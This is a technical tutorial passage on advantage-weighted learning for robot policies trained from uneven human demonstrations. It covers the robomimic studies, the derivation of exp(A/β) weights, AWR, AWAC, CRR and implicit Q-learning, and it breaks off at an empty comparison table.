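# Advantage-Weighted Learning from Mixed-Quality Human Demonstrations and Preference Labels

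## Uneven human data and the basic concepts

Advantage-weighted learning is a family of methods for training a policy (a rule, today usually a neural network, that picks an action in each situation) from recorded behaviour of varying quality. Training is much like ordinary supervised learning, except that a recorded action counts for more if it led to better results than usual in that situation. Researchers apply these methods mainly to robot demonstrations and to the fixed benchmark datasets of offline reinforcement learning. Researchers also use related methods to train language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better.

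Demonstrations are uneven in ordinary ways. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people steer a simulated robot arm by smartphone. In one task, Square, the arm picks up a square nut and puts it over a rod. Each person recorded fifty demonstrations. A demonstration is the sequence of observations and actions from one person doing the task. The datasets and their code are called robomimic. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined the Square recordings of two experienced and two inexperienced operators. The experienced pair lost their grip on the nut or grasped it a second time in 9 of 100 recordings, while the inexperienced pair did so in 38 of 100. The inexperienced pair also took 1.93 times as long on average, and one of them left the arm almost motionless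 for 11% of the time. All 200 recordings end with the nut on the rod, so they would all pass a check for success.

Behaviour cloning, the standard way to learn from such data, trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. It gives every recorded action equal weight, so the actions in a fumble count as much as those in a clean grasp. If operators hesitated above the rod in a third of the recordings, the best-fitting policy hesitates there about a third of the time. Slower operators also get more total weight, because their recordings contain more time steps. In a dataset with half its demonstrations from each pair of operators, the inexperienced pair supplied 66% of the training sequences under robomimic's default sampling.

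On real robots too, trained policies reproduce faults in the demonstrations, though some faults more than others. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions) to move blocks with two arms. The team trained four versions on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 contained pauses and detours. From the set with 0 to the set with 80, the average wrist path grew by 21.5 cm in the demonstrations and by 19.4 cm in the trained policy, about 90% as much. The policy reproduced only about 45% of the added jerkiness, and brief slowdowns showed no steady trend. The robot took 32.6 seconds to finish the task, up from 25.3. The detours clearly carried over, but the exact percentages come from one task and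 one model, so they are of little use for predicting results elsewhere.

### Policies, returns and advantages

Let s be the situation in the Square task where the gripper holds the nut slightly crooked above the rod. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty recordings pass through s. In twelve of them, the operator pushes straight down, and the nut seats in three of those. In the other eight, the operator straightens the nut first, and it seats in six. Each step receives a numerical score, called the reward, which is 1 when the nut lands on the rod and 0 otherwise.

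A policy gives each action a probability in each situation. The behaviour policy, the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the dataset, here pushes with probability 0.6 and straightens with probability 0.4. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, so in this example it is 1 for a recording that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. The value V(s) is the expected return from s, which is 9/20 or 0.45. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking a particular action a in s: 0.25 for pushing and 0.75 for straightening. The advantage is the difference between them:

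$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Pushing has an advantage of −0.20, and straightening has an advantage of +0.30. Weighted by how often people chose each action, the two cancel out because V(s) is the average over those same choices. If everyone had straightened the nut, V(s) would be 0.75 and straightening would have an advantage of zero. Advantage measures how an action compares with what people in the dataset usually did in that situation, not how good the action is in absolute terms.

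A cloned policy copies the 60–40 split and succeeds from s 45% of the time. A policy that always straightens succeeds 75% of the time, and every action it needs is already in the recordings. Offline reinforcement learning aims to find such a policy from a fixed dataset, without letting the robot try anything new. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim as finding and exploiting the good parts of the behaviour policy. Advantage weighting does this by multiplying each example's imitation loss by exp(A/β), where the constant β sets how sharply the weights favour high advantages. This is hard in practice because a real robot almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so a network has to estimate the values that the example obtained by counting outcomes.

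Whether a pause counts as a fault depends on the reward. If the reward for success is 1 regardless of when it happens, an operator who waits a second and then straightens the nut gets the same return as one who straightens it at once. Many methods therefore multiply the reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and twenty steps a second, a one-second pause cuts the return from 1 to about 0.82, so waiting has a negative advantage.

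### Preference labels and the Bradley–Terry model

Often nobody has written down a reward, and the data consists of comparisons instead. A labeller watches two clips of the robot, or reads two answers from a language model, and marks the better one. That record is a preference label. These labels are easy to collect because people can say which of two grasps looked better more readily than they can score each out of ten.

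The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item i a score r_i and makes the probability of preferring one item a logistic function of the score difference:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Suppose the clip in which the operator straightens the nut scores 2 and the clip with the push scores 1. The model then predicts that labellers choose the first clip 73% of the time. With a gap of 3, the prediction would be 95%, and with equal scores it would be 50%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores, or the network that computes them, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

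Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the model's predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. A labeller who compares two failed attempts still picks a winner, and the label doesn't record that both failed. The model also predicts that votes will split when two clips are nearly equally good, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that someone made a mistake.

### Four sources of unevenness

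**Low skill** is the obvious source of uneven data. An inexperienced operator misses the nut, tries again and gets there late. The remedy is to give poor actions less weight or to prevent them. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) observes that most work filters data after collection, and proposes giving operators feedback after each episode instead. The interface can also cause poor actions. The Maniformer team points out that if the video lags behind the arm, the operator notices an overshoot only after it has happened, waits, and then corrects it. A better interface removes that fault for every operator.

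**Different but equally valid styles** need a different solution. Suppose one operator carries the nut around the left of an obstacle and another carries it around the right. Both succeed and both actions have an advantage near zero, so advantage weighting favors neither. A policy that outputs a single action and trains on squared error learns the average of the two, which runs straight into the obstacle. A policy that can represent several distinct actions at once, such as a mixture of bell curves, helps avoid this. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single predicted action, success on the data from several people fell significantly, with a 58% relative drop on a two-armed handover task. Their test doesn't separate style from skill, since those recordings differ in both.

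Bad luck can make a good action look poor, and good luck can make a poor action look good. In the example, two of the eight operators who straightened the nut still failed, while three who pushed succeeded. A policy cloned from only the nine successes still pushes a third of the time. It succeeds from s in 58% of attempts, which is better than 45% but well short of the 75% available from always straightening the nut. The remedy is to judge an action by its average over many outcomes, which is what a value estimate provides. Prudencio and colleagues note more generally that good behaviour is hard to tell from lucky behaviour when outcomes are random, and that value functions make it easier to reason about expected consequences.

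**Labelling error** is a mistake in the record of how good a behaviour was, and it does not change the behaviour itself. For example, a labeller clicks the wrong clip or marks a failed episode as a success. Plain cloning does not use these labels, so the errors do not affect it. A method that treats them as correct will push the policy towards the worse behaviour. The remedy has to address the labels, for instance by estimating how often they are reversed.

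A real dataset mixes all of these, and they can look alike. A slow approach to the rod may come from a nervous beginner or a careful expert, and we can tell which only from its consequences.

### The robomimic results of 2021

Mandlekar and colleagues graded their six operators by experience, rating two "better", two "okay" and two "worse". They did not grade individual demonstrations. Each pair recorded 100 demonstrations in total for each single-arm task. The team then trained cloning and offline reinforcement learning methods on each pair's data separately, with a reward only for completing the task.

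The table gives success rates in percent on Square and on Can, an easier task in which the arm moves a can from one bin to another. Recurrent cloning uses a network with a memory of recent steps. BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) picks the action with the highest Q-value among actions similar to those in the dataset, and CQL (conservative Q-learning) keeps its Q-values low to avoid overestimating untried actions.

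| Task and grade | Mean length (steps) | Cloning | Recurrent cloning | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, better | 143 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 62.0 | 20.7 |
| Can, okay | 181 | 72.0 | 95.3 | 58.0 | 22.0 |
| Can, worse | 304 | 56.7 | 92.0 | 29.3 | 4.0 |
| Square, better | 185 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 | 0.7 |
| Square, okay | 265 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Square, worse | 357 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |

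As expected, cloning did worse with data from less skilled operators. BCQ and CQL were designed to handle mixed data, but surprisingly they did worse than plain cloning on every grade of human data. On data from partly trained robot policies, BCQ had beaten cloning by 91.3% to 65.3% on a simple lifting task, so the problem seemed specific to human data.

Offline reinforcement learning looked even worse on a simpler test. One experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, placing the can correctly in one and tossing it out of the workspace in the other. Recurrent cloning is nearly perfect when trained on 100 good demonstrations alone, so a method that could tell the good from the bad should have come close to that. BCQ reached 44.7% and CQL 6.0%, while recurrent cloning reached 70.0%. IRIS, which combines value estimates with a memory of recent steps,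 scored highest at 75.3%.

These scores are the best from each training run, averaged over three runs, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance. BCQ and CQL, two early offline methods, failed on the human demonstrations, but neither weights an imitation loss by advantage, so the results don't test advantage weighting. Researchers still use the recordings, which are among the benchmarks for *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), an offline reinforcement learning method for manipulation.

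### What a worse demonstration is worth

Guo and colleagues trained recurrent cloning policies on 12 to 100 Square demonstrations from the same operators, using the better pair, the worse pair, or a mixture. They then compared how many demonstrations each group needed to reach the same success rate. Within robomimic's limit of 25 seconds, the worse pair needed 1.55 times as many as the better pair. With 100 seconds allowed, the ratio fell to 1.11. Most of the gap on Square therefore came from slowness, which the policies had learned from the operators. Among attempts that succeeded with a single grasp, policies trained on the worse pair took 1.95 times as long from grasp to finish as those trained on the better pair, and the ratio in the demonstrations was 1.74. The extra time helped much less on Can, where the ratio of demonstrations needed fell only from 1.88 to 1.61.

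A Square dataset split evenly between the two groups needed 13% more demonstrations than the groups' separate values predict. This excess barely changed across time limits from 20 to 200 seconds. It also remained when every demonstration had an equal chance of selection, so the extra time steps in slow recordings do not explain it. Guo and colleagues consider their result consistent with an earlier proposal that people who work at different speeds give the policy conflicting actions for the same input. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on data from only one of the two better operators had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy trained on data from both, though pooling also halves the number of demonstrations from each person.

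Weaker demonstrations can still be useful. Guo and colleagues made four comparisons in which they added between 12 and 40 worse demonstrations to better ones, and success rose in all four. In earlier work by Mandlekar and colleagues, adding 100 worse demonstrations to 100 better ones on Square raised the success rate of recurrent cloning from 66.0% to 73.3% but lowered that of plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%.

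The grades are only a rough guide to individual operators. When Guo and colleagues trained policies on each of the six operators' data separately, with three training runs per operator, one "worse" operator yielded better policies than one of the "okay" ones. The pairing of operators also mattered. With 100 demonstrations, pairing one "better" operator with one of the two "worse" operators required about 30% more data than predicted, while pairing the same operator with the other required about 15% less.

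## How an advantage becomes a training weight

The experience grades in robomimic apply to people, but the same person can grasp the nut cleanly and then fumble it at the rod. Advantage weighting instead weights each action by exp(A/β). Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived this weight in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* as the solution to the problem of improving on the behaviour policy as much as possible while staying close to it.

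### Deriving the weight

Let μ(a|s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation s, and let π(a|s) be the same probability for the new policy. The gain in expected return from switching to π equals the advantage of the actions π takes, added up over the situations π reaches. But the dataset contains the situations that μ reached, and a better policy will reach others. Peng and colleagues use the recorded situations anyway and limit how much π can differ from μ, because the substitution is accurate only while the two policies behave alike.

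They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \| \mu) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$$

It is zero when the policies agree and infinite if π ever takes an action that μ never takes. In a single situation, the problem is to choose the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise the expected advantage, with the divergence at most δ and the probabilities summing to 1. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, β to the first and α to the second:

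$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \pi(a|s) A(s,a) + \beta\Big(\delta - \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\Big) + \alpha\Big(1 - \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) is zero:

$$A(s,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} - \beta - \alpha = 0$$

Solving for π gives the target policy:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \mu(a|s)\, \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

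Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities in situation s sum to 1. The multiplier β is the temperature, and a tighter limit on distance corresponds to a larger β. In practice, Peng and colleagues limit the average distance over all situations, so one β applies everywhere. They set β by hand, which leaves the limit δ implicit.

The robot needs a network π_θ that also handles new situations, so the last step fits one to π*. The network should give high probability to actions drawn from π*. We can't draw actions from π*, but the dataset contains actions drawn from μ, and the two differ by a known factor. Multiplying by that factor turns the fit into an average over the recorded data D:

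$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{Z(s)} \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right) \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\right]$$

This is weighted maximum likelihood. Without the weight it would be behaviour cloning. The probability μ(a|s) no longer appears, so training does not require estimating how likely each operator was to choose each action.

### One situation with three actions

Suppose the dataset contains three actions in some situation, each taken a third of the time, with Q-values of 10, 8 and 3. Their average, V, is 7, so the advantages are +3, +1 and −4. At β = 2, the weights are exp(1.5) = 4.48, exp(0.5) = 1.65 and exp(−2) = 0.14. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the new policy's probabilities for the three actions, about 72%, 26% and 2%.

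The table shows the same calculation for other temperatures. It also includes advantage filtering at zero, which keeps the actions with positive advantage and gives them equal weight. The last column is the KL divergence from the behaviour policy.

| Rule | Share of Q = 10 (%) | Share of Q = 8 (%) | Share of Q = 3 (%) | Average Q | Distance from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 33 | 33 | 33 | 7.00 | 0 |
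| β = 10 | 43 | 35 | 21 | 7.79 | 0.04 |
| β = 2 | 72 | 26 | 2 | 9.32 | 0.42 |
| β = 0.5 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 9.96 | 1.01 |
| Filter at zero | 50 | 50 | 0 | 9.00 | 0.41 |

At β = 10 the policy is close to cloning, and at β = 0.5 it almost always takes the best action. The filter moves about as far from the behaviour policy as β = 2 does, but gains less, because it gives advantages of 3 and 1 the same weight. No rule could gain more than the exponential for the same distance, because the exponential is the solution to maximizing the gain at a given distance. This assumes that the Q-values are right. If the Q-value of 10 were a chance overestimate of a true value of 6, the policy at β = 0.5 would take a mediocre action 98% of the time.

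The temperature β has the same units as the return. If all rewards were multiplied by 100, β would also have to be multiplied by 100 to leave the policy unchanged, so a value of β from one paper means little on another task.

### Why the normaliser drops out

The formula for the fit includes Z(s), but practical implementations leave it out. Z(s) is the same for every action in a situation, so omitting it changes how much that situation counts in training but not which actions the policy should prefer there. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, showed that the simplified objective imitates the same target policy but weights situations differently.

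The change in proportions can be large. In the example, Z, the average of the three weights, is 2.09 at β = 2. A situation where every action is equally good has Z = 1, so without the normaliser the three-action situation counts about twice as much. That seems reasonable, since the choice of action matters more there. At β = 0.5, though, Z is 137, and a few such situations could carry most of the total weight in training.

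Nair, Gupta and colleagues tested whether keeping the normaliser helps in *AWAC*. Their method, advantage weighted actor-critic, is a successor to Peng's, and they tested it on a simulated five-fingered hand. With an estimate of Z(s) in the weights, the hand rotated a pen successfully in 84% of attempts after further practice, but never opened a door or moved a ball to a target. Without the estimate, the success rates on these tasks were 98%, 95% and 54% respectively. Nair and colleagues suggest that errors in estimating Z(s) did more harm than the correction did good. They estimated it from ten actions sampled from the policy in training, whereas the Z(s) in the derivation averages over the behaviour policy. The result is evidence against that noisy estimate, and an exact normaliser might have done better.

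They also argue that the omission should generally do little harm. The situations in the dataset already differ from those the trained policy will encounter, so their original proportions aren't worth preserving exactly. A flexible network can also fit many situations well at once.

### The advantage-weighted regression algorithm

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the algorithm that Peng and colleagues built on this derivation, consists of two regressions that alternate. They designed it for a policy that keeps practising, with a buffer that holds its 50,000 most recent time steps:

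1. Run the current policy and add the recordings to the buffer.
2. Fit V(s) to the returns R in the buffer by minimising the squared error (R − V(s))².
3. Give each recorded action the weight exp((R − V(s))/β), or 20 if the exponential exceeds 20.
4. Fit the policy to the recorded actions by weighted maximum likelihood, and return to step 1.

Training on a fixed dataset skips step 1 and uses the dataset in place of the buffer. Peng and colleagues set β to 0.05 in all their experiments. In each round, they updated the value network 200 times and the policy 1,000 times, on batches of 256 time steps. They also found that TD(λ), which blends observed rewards with earlier value estimates, worked somewhat better than the raw return because it is less noisy.

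The buffer contains data from many earlier versions of the policy, just as a human dataset comes from many operators. Peng and colleagues considered fitting a separate value function for each version, but each would have had too little data. They showed that a single V(s), fitted to all the data, estimates the average needed in the derivation, which weights each policy by how often it visits s. A dataset from six operators therefore needs only one baseline.

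On standard simulated locomotion tasks, AWR scored far above its predecessor, reward-weighted regression (9,136 against 1,400 on HalfCheetah, a running task). It matched soft actor-critic, a leading method of the time, on HalfCheetah but was well behind it on a humanoid (4,996 against 8,048). Removing V(s), or removing old data from the buffer, hurt AWR more than any other change. On fixed datasets of a million time steps per task, AWR matched or outperformed the policies that produced the data. Those policies were all trained programs, so the results are weak evidence of how AWR would perform with human demonstrators of uneven skill.

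### What each method changed

**Reward-weighted regression**, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal published in 2007, weights each action by exp(R/β), where R is the whole return. It trains the policy only on the latest data, which it then discards. Because it subtracts no baseline, situations where every action leads to a high return dominate training. If every Q-value in the three-action example were 7 higher, each action's share of the weight would stay the same, but at β = 2 the situation would count 33 times as much in training.

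**Relative entropy policy search** (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) introduced the KL limit and solved for β instead of fixing it. Its weights contain a term that resembles an advantage, but computing that term requires solving a more complicated optimisation problem than the regression in AWR. Peng and colleagues obtained a true advantage by maximising the improvement over the behaviour policy, whereas the earlier work maximised the return itself.

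**MARWIL** (monotonic advantage re-weighted imitation learning), the 2018 method of Wang, Xiong and colleagues, applied exponential weights to fixed datasets from unknown policies, including recordings of people playing a mobile battle game. It subtracts a learned V(s) from the return and divides the result by a running average of its size, so that one temperature suits different tasks. In the MARWIL paper, β multiplies the advantage, so a larger β makes the weights sharper. On TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the score rose from 2,710 with plain cloning to 9,492 at the sharpest setting tried. The score was still rising at that setting, so the experiment doesn't show when sharper weights start to lower it.

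AWR followed in 2019. In 2020, Nair and colleagues, with AWAC, and Wang, Novikov and colleagues, with *Critic Regularized Regression* (CRR), independently replaced the observed return with a learned Q-value. *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (2022) notes that CRR with exponential weights is equivalent to AWAC when the dataset is fixed. Implicit Q-learning, a later method, estimates values differently but uses the same weighted policy step.

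Learned Q-values correct for luck. In the nut example from the previous section, AWR with raw returns gives every success the same high weight, so as β shrinks it approaches cloning only the successes, including the lucky pushes. With correct Q-values, every push gets a low weight whether it succeeded or not, and as β shrinks the policy stops pushing.

Wang, Novikov and colleagues give an example where weights based on returns favour the worse action. The first option pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always pays 0.9. The first option makes up two thirds of the recorded choices, and those that paid 1 get the highest weight. As a result, the policy chooses the first option at least 58% of the time at every temperature.

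AWAC and CRR also use the current policy as the baseline for judging each action, while MARWIL and AWR use the policies that produced the dataset. CRR estimates its baseline by sampling several actions from the policy in training and averaging their Q-values. The baseline rises as the policy improves, which affects a filter most. In the three-action example, the first round of filtering leaves the actions worth 10 and 8 in equal shares, so the baseline rises from 7 to 9. In the second round, only the action worth 10 passes. With exponential weights, the shares stay at 72%, 26% and 2%, because changing the baseline multiplies all three weights by the same factor.

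Q-values are harder to learn than an average of observed returns. AWAC and CRR train Q(s,a) to match the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the policy's next action. If that action was never recorded, the data can't correct a wrong estimate of its value, and the error spreads to earlier steps.

### Clipping, normalising and filtering

Exponential weights grow so quickly that a single mistaken advantage can outweigh the rest of a batch, so researchers have tried several other shapes. Wang, Xiong and colleagues proved that the target policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy in every situation if it raises the probability of actions with higher advantages relative to those with lower ones. Many of these shapes meet that condition. The proof assumes exact advantages. For a network that only approximates the target, the guaranteed improvement is smaller, and a poor fit can eliminate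 it.

**Clipped exponential** weights have a maximum, which AWR sets at 20, so every action with an advantage above about 3β gets the same weight. With β = 0.05, that is any advantage above about 0.15. In the three-action example, the cap has no effect at β = 2, where the largest weight is 4.48. At β = 0.5, it cuts the best action's weight from 403 to 20. The top two actions' shares of the total weight then change from 98% and 2% to 73% and 27%, almost the same as at β = 2. The cap may therefore undo much of the effect of lowering β to make the policy more selective.

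Batch-normalised weights add up to a fixed total in each training batch. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) used them in a version of CRR. They prevent a batch with many high advantages from causing an unusually large update. But normalising doesn't change the ratios between weights in a batch, so an action mistakenly given a weight of 403 still dominates the others. It also makes an action's weight depend on which other actions are in the batch. MARWIL rescales the advantage before taking the exponential, which changes the ratios between weights and amounts to adjusting β.

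**A binary filter** gives weight 1 to actions with positive advantage and 0 to the rest. It has no temperature to tune, and overestimating an advantage can't raise an action's weight above 1. But it gives slightly good and very good actions the same weight, and a small error in an advantage near zero can switch an action's weight between 0 and 1.

Wang, Novikov and colleagues compared the filter with exponential weights on nine simulated control tasks. The filter had the higher average return on six, though some of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. On the humanoid running task, exponential weights had an average return of 586, compared with 412 for the filter and 382 for cloning. The researchers also tested a stricter filter, which keeps an action only if its Q-value is higher than that of the best of several actions sampled from the policy. It did slightly better than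 the ordinary filter on several easy tasks but scored only 226 on the humanoid task, well below cloning, plausibly because it discards too much data when good behaviour is hard to learn. All nine tasks used scripted rewards and were very different from learning from recordings of people steering a robot arm.

### What weighting cannot do

The target policy multiplies μ(a|s) by a positive number. If nobody took an action in a situation, μ(a|s) is zero, so the target policy also gives that action zero probability at every temperature. In the example, a fourth action with a Q-value of 12 would get zero probability unless someone had recorded it. If all twenty operators had pushed the crooked nut straight down, the weighted policy would push it straight down too.

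This is partly deliberate, since Q-values for unrecorded actions are the least reliable. Wang, Novikov and colleagues proved that CRR chooses only recorded actions when the policy is a table with a separate entry for every situation. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, which can still average two equally good paths around an obstacle and steer into it. The weights don't prevent this.

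Because the weights are always positive, weighting never directly pushes the policy away from a bad action. It only gives that action less influence than its alternatives. The weights also depend on how well the value network identifies similar situations. Exact situations rarely repeat on a real robot, and if V(s) were estimated from only the one action recorded in each situation, it would equal Q(s,a) and every recorded action would have an advantage of zero.

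Within these limits, a weighted policy can still outperform every person who contributed data. One operator may grasp well but place badly, while another does the reverse. The policy can combine good parts of different recordings even if no recording is good throughout, which Prudencio and colleagues call compositionality. With a very low β and accurate values, the policy would take the best recorded action in each situation, whoever supplied it.

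CRR can also sharpen the policy after training. At run time, Wang, Novikov and colleagues sample several actions from the trained policy and choose one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). In the three-action example, applying β = 2 a second time raises the best action's share from 72% to 88%, the same share that training with β = 1 gives. The robot has to run the Q-network to do this, and it can still choose only among the actions that the policy proposes.

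### Diffusion and flow-matching policies

The weighted objective contains log π_θ(a|s), the log-probability of a recorded action. This is easy to compute when the policy's action distribution is a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. Many recent robot policies use diffusion or flow matching because these methods can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. These policies start from random noise and refine it into an action over many small steps. Computing an action's probability would require tracking how those steps expand or compress the noise distribution, which takes too much computation to repeat for every training example.

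These policies already train without that probability, and the weight can multiply the loss they do use. In flow matching, a training step takes a recorded action a, draws random noise z, picks a random point τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two into x_τ = (1 − τ)z + τa. The network v_θ receives the mixture and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. Advantage weighting multiplies the squared error:

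$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right) \left\| v_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, s) - (a - z) \right\|^2\right]$$

The network that minimises a weighted squared error predicts a weighted average. It would learn the same average without weights from a dataset where each action appeared in proportion to exp(A/β). An ideal flow policy would therefore produce the three actions in the example 72%, 26% and 2% of the time, as before. The same argument applies to diffusion, where the network typically predicts the noise. A programmer can instead leave the loss unweighted and draw training examples in proportion to their weights.

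Advantage weighting needs only one number per recorded action. Training the policy to maximise Q directly would mean passing gradients back through every refinement step, which is slow and often unstable.

Another approach puts the advantage into the sampling process. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, start from the same target policy and take the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the action:

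$$\nabla_a \log \pi^*(a|s) = \nabla_a \log \mu(a|s) + \frac{1}{\beta} \nabla_a A(s,a)$$

Z(s) drops out because it doesn't depend on the action. A diffusion model trained by plain cloning learns the first term, so in principle the robot could clone the whole dataset and add the advantage gradient while generating an action. But the equation holds only for finished actions, and the value network would have to supply gradients for partly denoised actions unlike any in the dataset. Zhou and Levine avoid those gradients by giving the policy the advantage as an input, and they cite the instability of loss weighting as one reason to prefer conditioning.

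## Estimating values and advantages from a fixed dataset

Computing the weight exp(A/β) requires an advantage for every recorded action, but a dataset contains only observations, actions and perhaps a label for whether the attempt succeeded. Someone has to choose a reward, and a network then has to estimate how much reward each action leads to. Two standard estimators can rank the same two actions differently when applied to the same recordings.

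### Success labels, step counts and progress scores

The simplest reward is a success label, where a person looks at the end of a recording and marks it 1 or 0. Labeling this way takes little work and is usually reliable, but without a discount the label doesn't distinguish a clean success from a clumsy one. The 200 Square recordings that Guo and colleagues examined all end in success, so every return would be 1 and every advantage would be zero.

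A step-count reward gives −1 for every time step until the task is complete, so V(s) is the negative of the expected number of steps remaining. At twenty steps a second, a one-second pause lowers the return by 20. Failures need separate treatment, because an operator who drops the nut after 100 steps would get a return of −100, better than the −300 or so of a slow success. Programmers can add a large penalty for failure or estimate the remaining time from successes alone. A step-count reward also penalizes an operator who slows down to protect a fragile object.

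Discounting a success label also rewards speed, but this signal fades with distance from the goal. With γ = 0.99, wasting one step lowers the discounted return by 0.0082 when the goal is 20 steps away and by 0.0005 when it is 300 steps away. At β = 0.05, the efficient action gets 18% more weight than the wasteful one in the first case and only 1% more in the second. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, prove a related limit for policies that receive a goal as input. When Q-values differ little relative to the temperature and the goal carries little information about the next action, the weighted policy must stay close to the dataset's average behavior across all goals. An undiscounted step count avoids the fading because a wasted step always adds 1 to the count.

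A progress score is a network's estimate, from camera images, of how much of the task is complete. The training labels often come from timestamps, so a frame halfway through a successful recording gets 0.5 without hand labeling. But a frame's label then depends on what happens later. If an operator grips the nut at step 60, that frame gets 0.4 in a 150-step recording but 0.24 in a 250-step recording where the operator later has a long fumble at the rod. Rewards can also come from preference labels, which require separate methods.

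### Monte Carlo returns and bootstrapping

A Monte Carlo estimate of the advantage takes the return that followed an action and subtracts the baseline, as AWR does in its simplest form. With enough data, the average return is the correct value for the behaviour policy, so the method has no systematic error. Its weakness is variance, because each return includes the randomness in the rest of the episode and the operator's later choices, and longer episodes contain more of both.

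Bootstrapping replaces the later part of the return with the network's own estimate. An n-step target for Q(s_t, a_t) is:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

With n = 1, the target includes randomness from only one step. If n extends to the end of the episode, the target is the Monte Carlo return.

Bootstrapping lowers variance but adds bias, because an error in V(s_{t+n}) enters the target and then spreads to the values of earlier situations. Suppose each round of fitting leaves the values too high by a small amount b. In a long task with γ = 0.99, this error can accumulate to b/(1 − γ), or 100b, with one-step targets, and to b/(1 − γ¹⁰), or about 10.5b, with ten-step targets. A larger n therefore reduces this error in long tasks, but a ten-step target also depends on the same operator's next nine actions, whether good or bad.

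### Whose value the estimate describes

A Monte Carlo baseline estimates the average return contributors got from a state, weighted by how often each person visited it. If most recordings come from beginners, this average can be low enough for a mediocre action to have a positive advantage and pass a filter with a threshold of zero.

Monte Carlo returns also mix the quality of an action with the later skill of whoever took it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two operators each attempt the Square task ten times. One takes a firm grasp and gets the nut above the rod in eight attempts, but seats it in two. The other takes a loose grasp and gets the nut there in four attempts, but seats it every time. The average return is 0.2 after a firm grasp and 0.4 after a loose one. With a baseline of 0.3, the loose grasp has an advantage of +0.1 and the firm grasp −0.1, although the firm grasp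 got the nut above the rod twice as often.

Bootstrapping from the state above the rod corrects this. Six of the twelve attempts that reached that state succeeded, so its value is 0.5 regardless of who is operating. The firm grasp has a value of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the loose grasp 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the advantages change sign. A policy can then copy the grasp from one operator and the placement from the other, which researchers call stitching.

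This works only if the observation when the nut is above the rod contains everything that affects the outcome. If the camera can't show that a loose grasp is about to let the nut slip, loose and secure grasps look identical but have different values. Bootstrapping would then join parts of recordings that don't fit together.

### Implicit Q-learning and expectiles

The value of 0.5 assumes that an average operator takes over above the rod. A trained policy should do better, since it can copy the operator who always seats the nut. Ordinary Q-learning would use the highest Q-value available there, but it searches over actions that nobody recorded and tends to pick those with overestimated values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) approximates the maximum using only recorded actions.

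Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), uses a statistic called an expectile. For a number τ between 0 and 1, the τ-expectile of a random quantity X is the value m that minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(X < m)|\,(X - m)^2\right]$$

The indicator **1**(X < m) equals 1 when X is below m and 0 otherwise, so squared errors have weight τ when X is above m and 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and m is the mean. If outcomes of 0 and 1 are equally common and τ = 0.9, setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9(1 − m) = 0.1m, so m = 0.9, while the mean is 0.5.

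IQL trains three things, whose losses *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) sets out side by side:

1. Fit V(s) to the τ-expectile of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions.
2. Fit Q(s,a) to r + γV(s′) by ordinary squared error, where s′ is the next situation.
3. Fit the policy by weighted imitation, with weights exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

*HOFLON* (2025) explains that as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the highest value that the recorded actions support. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is again the average over recorded actions. The table shows the estimators applied to the two operators, with each operator's way of placing the nut treated as a single action.

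| Estimator | Value above the rod | Firm grasp | Loose grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
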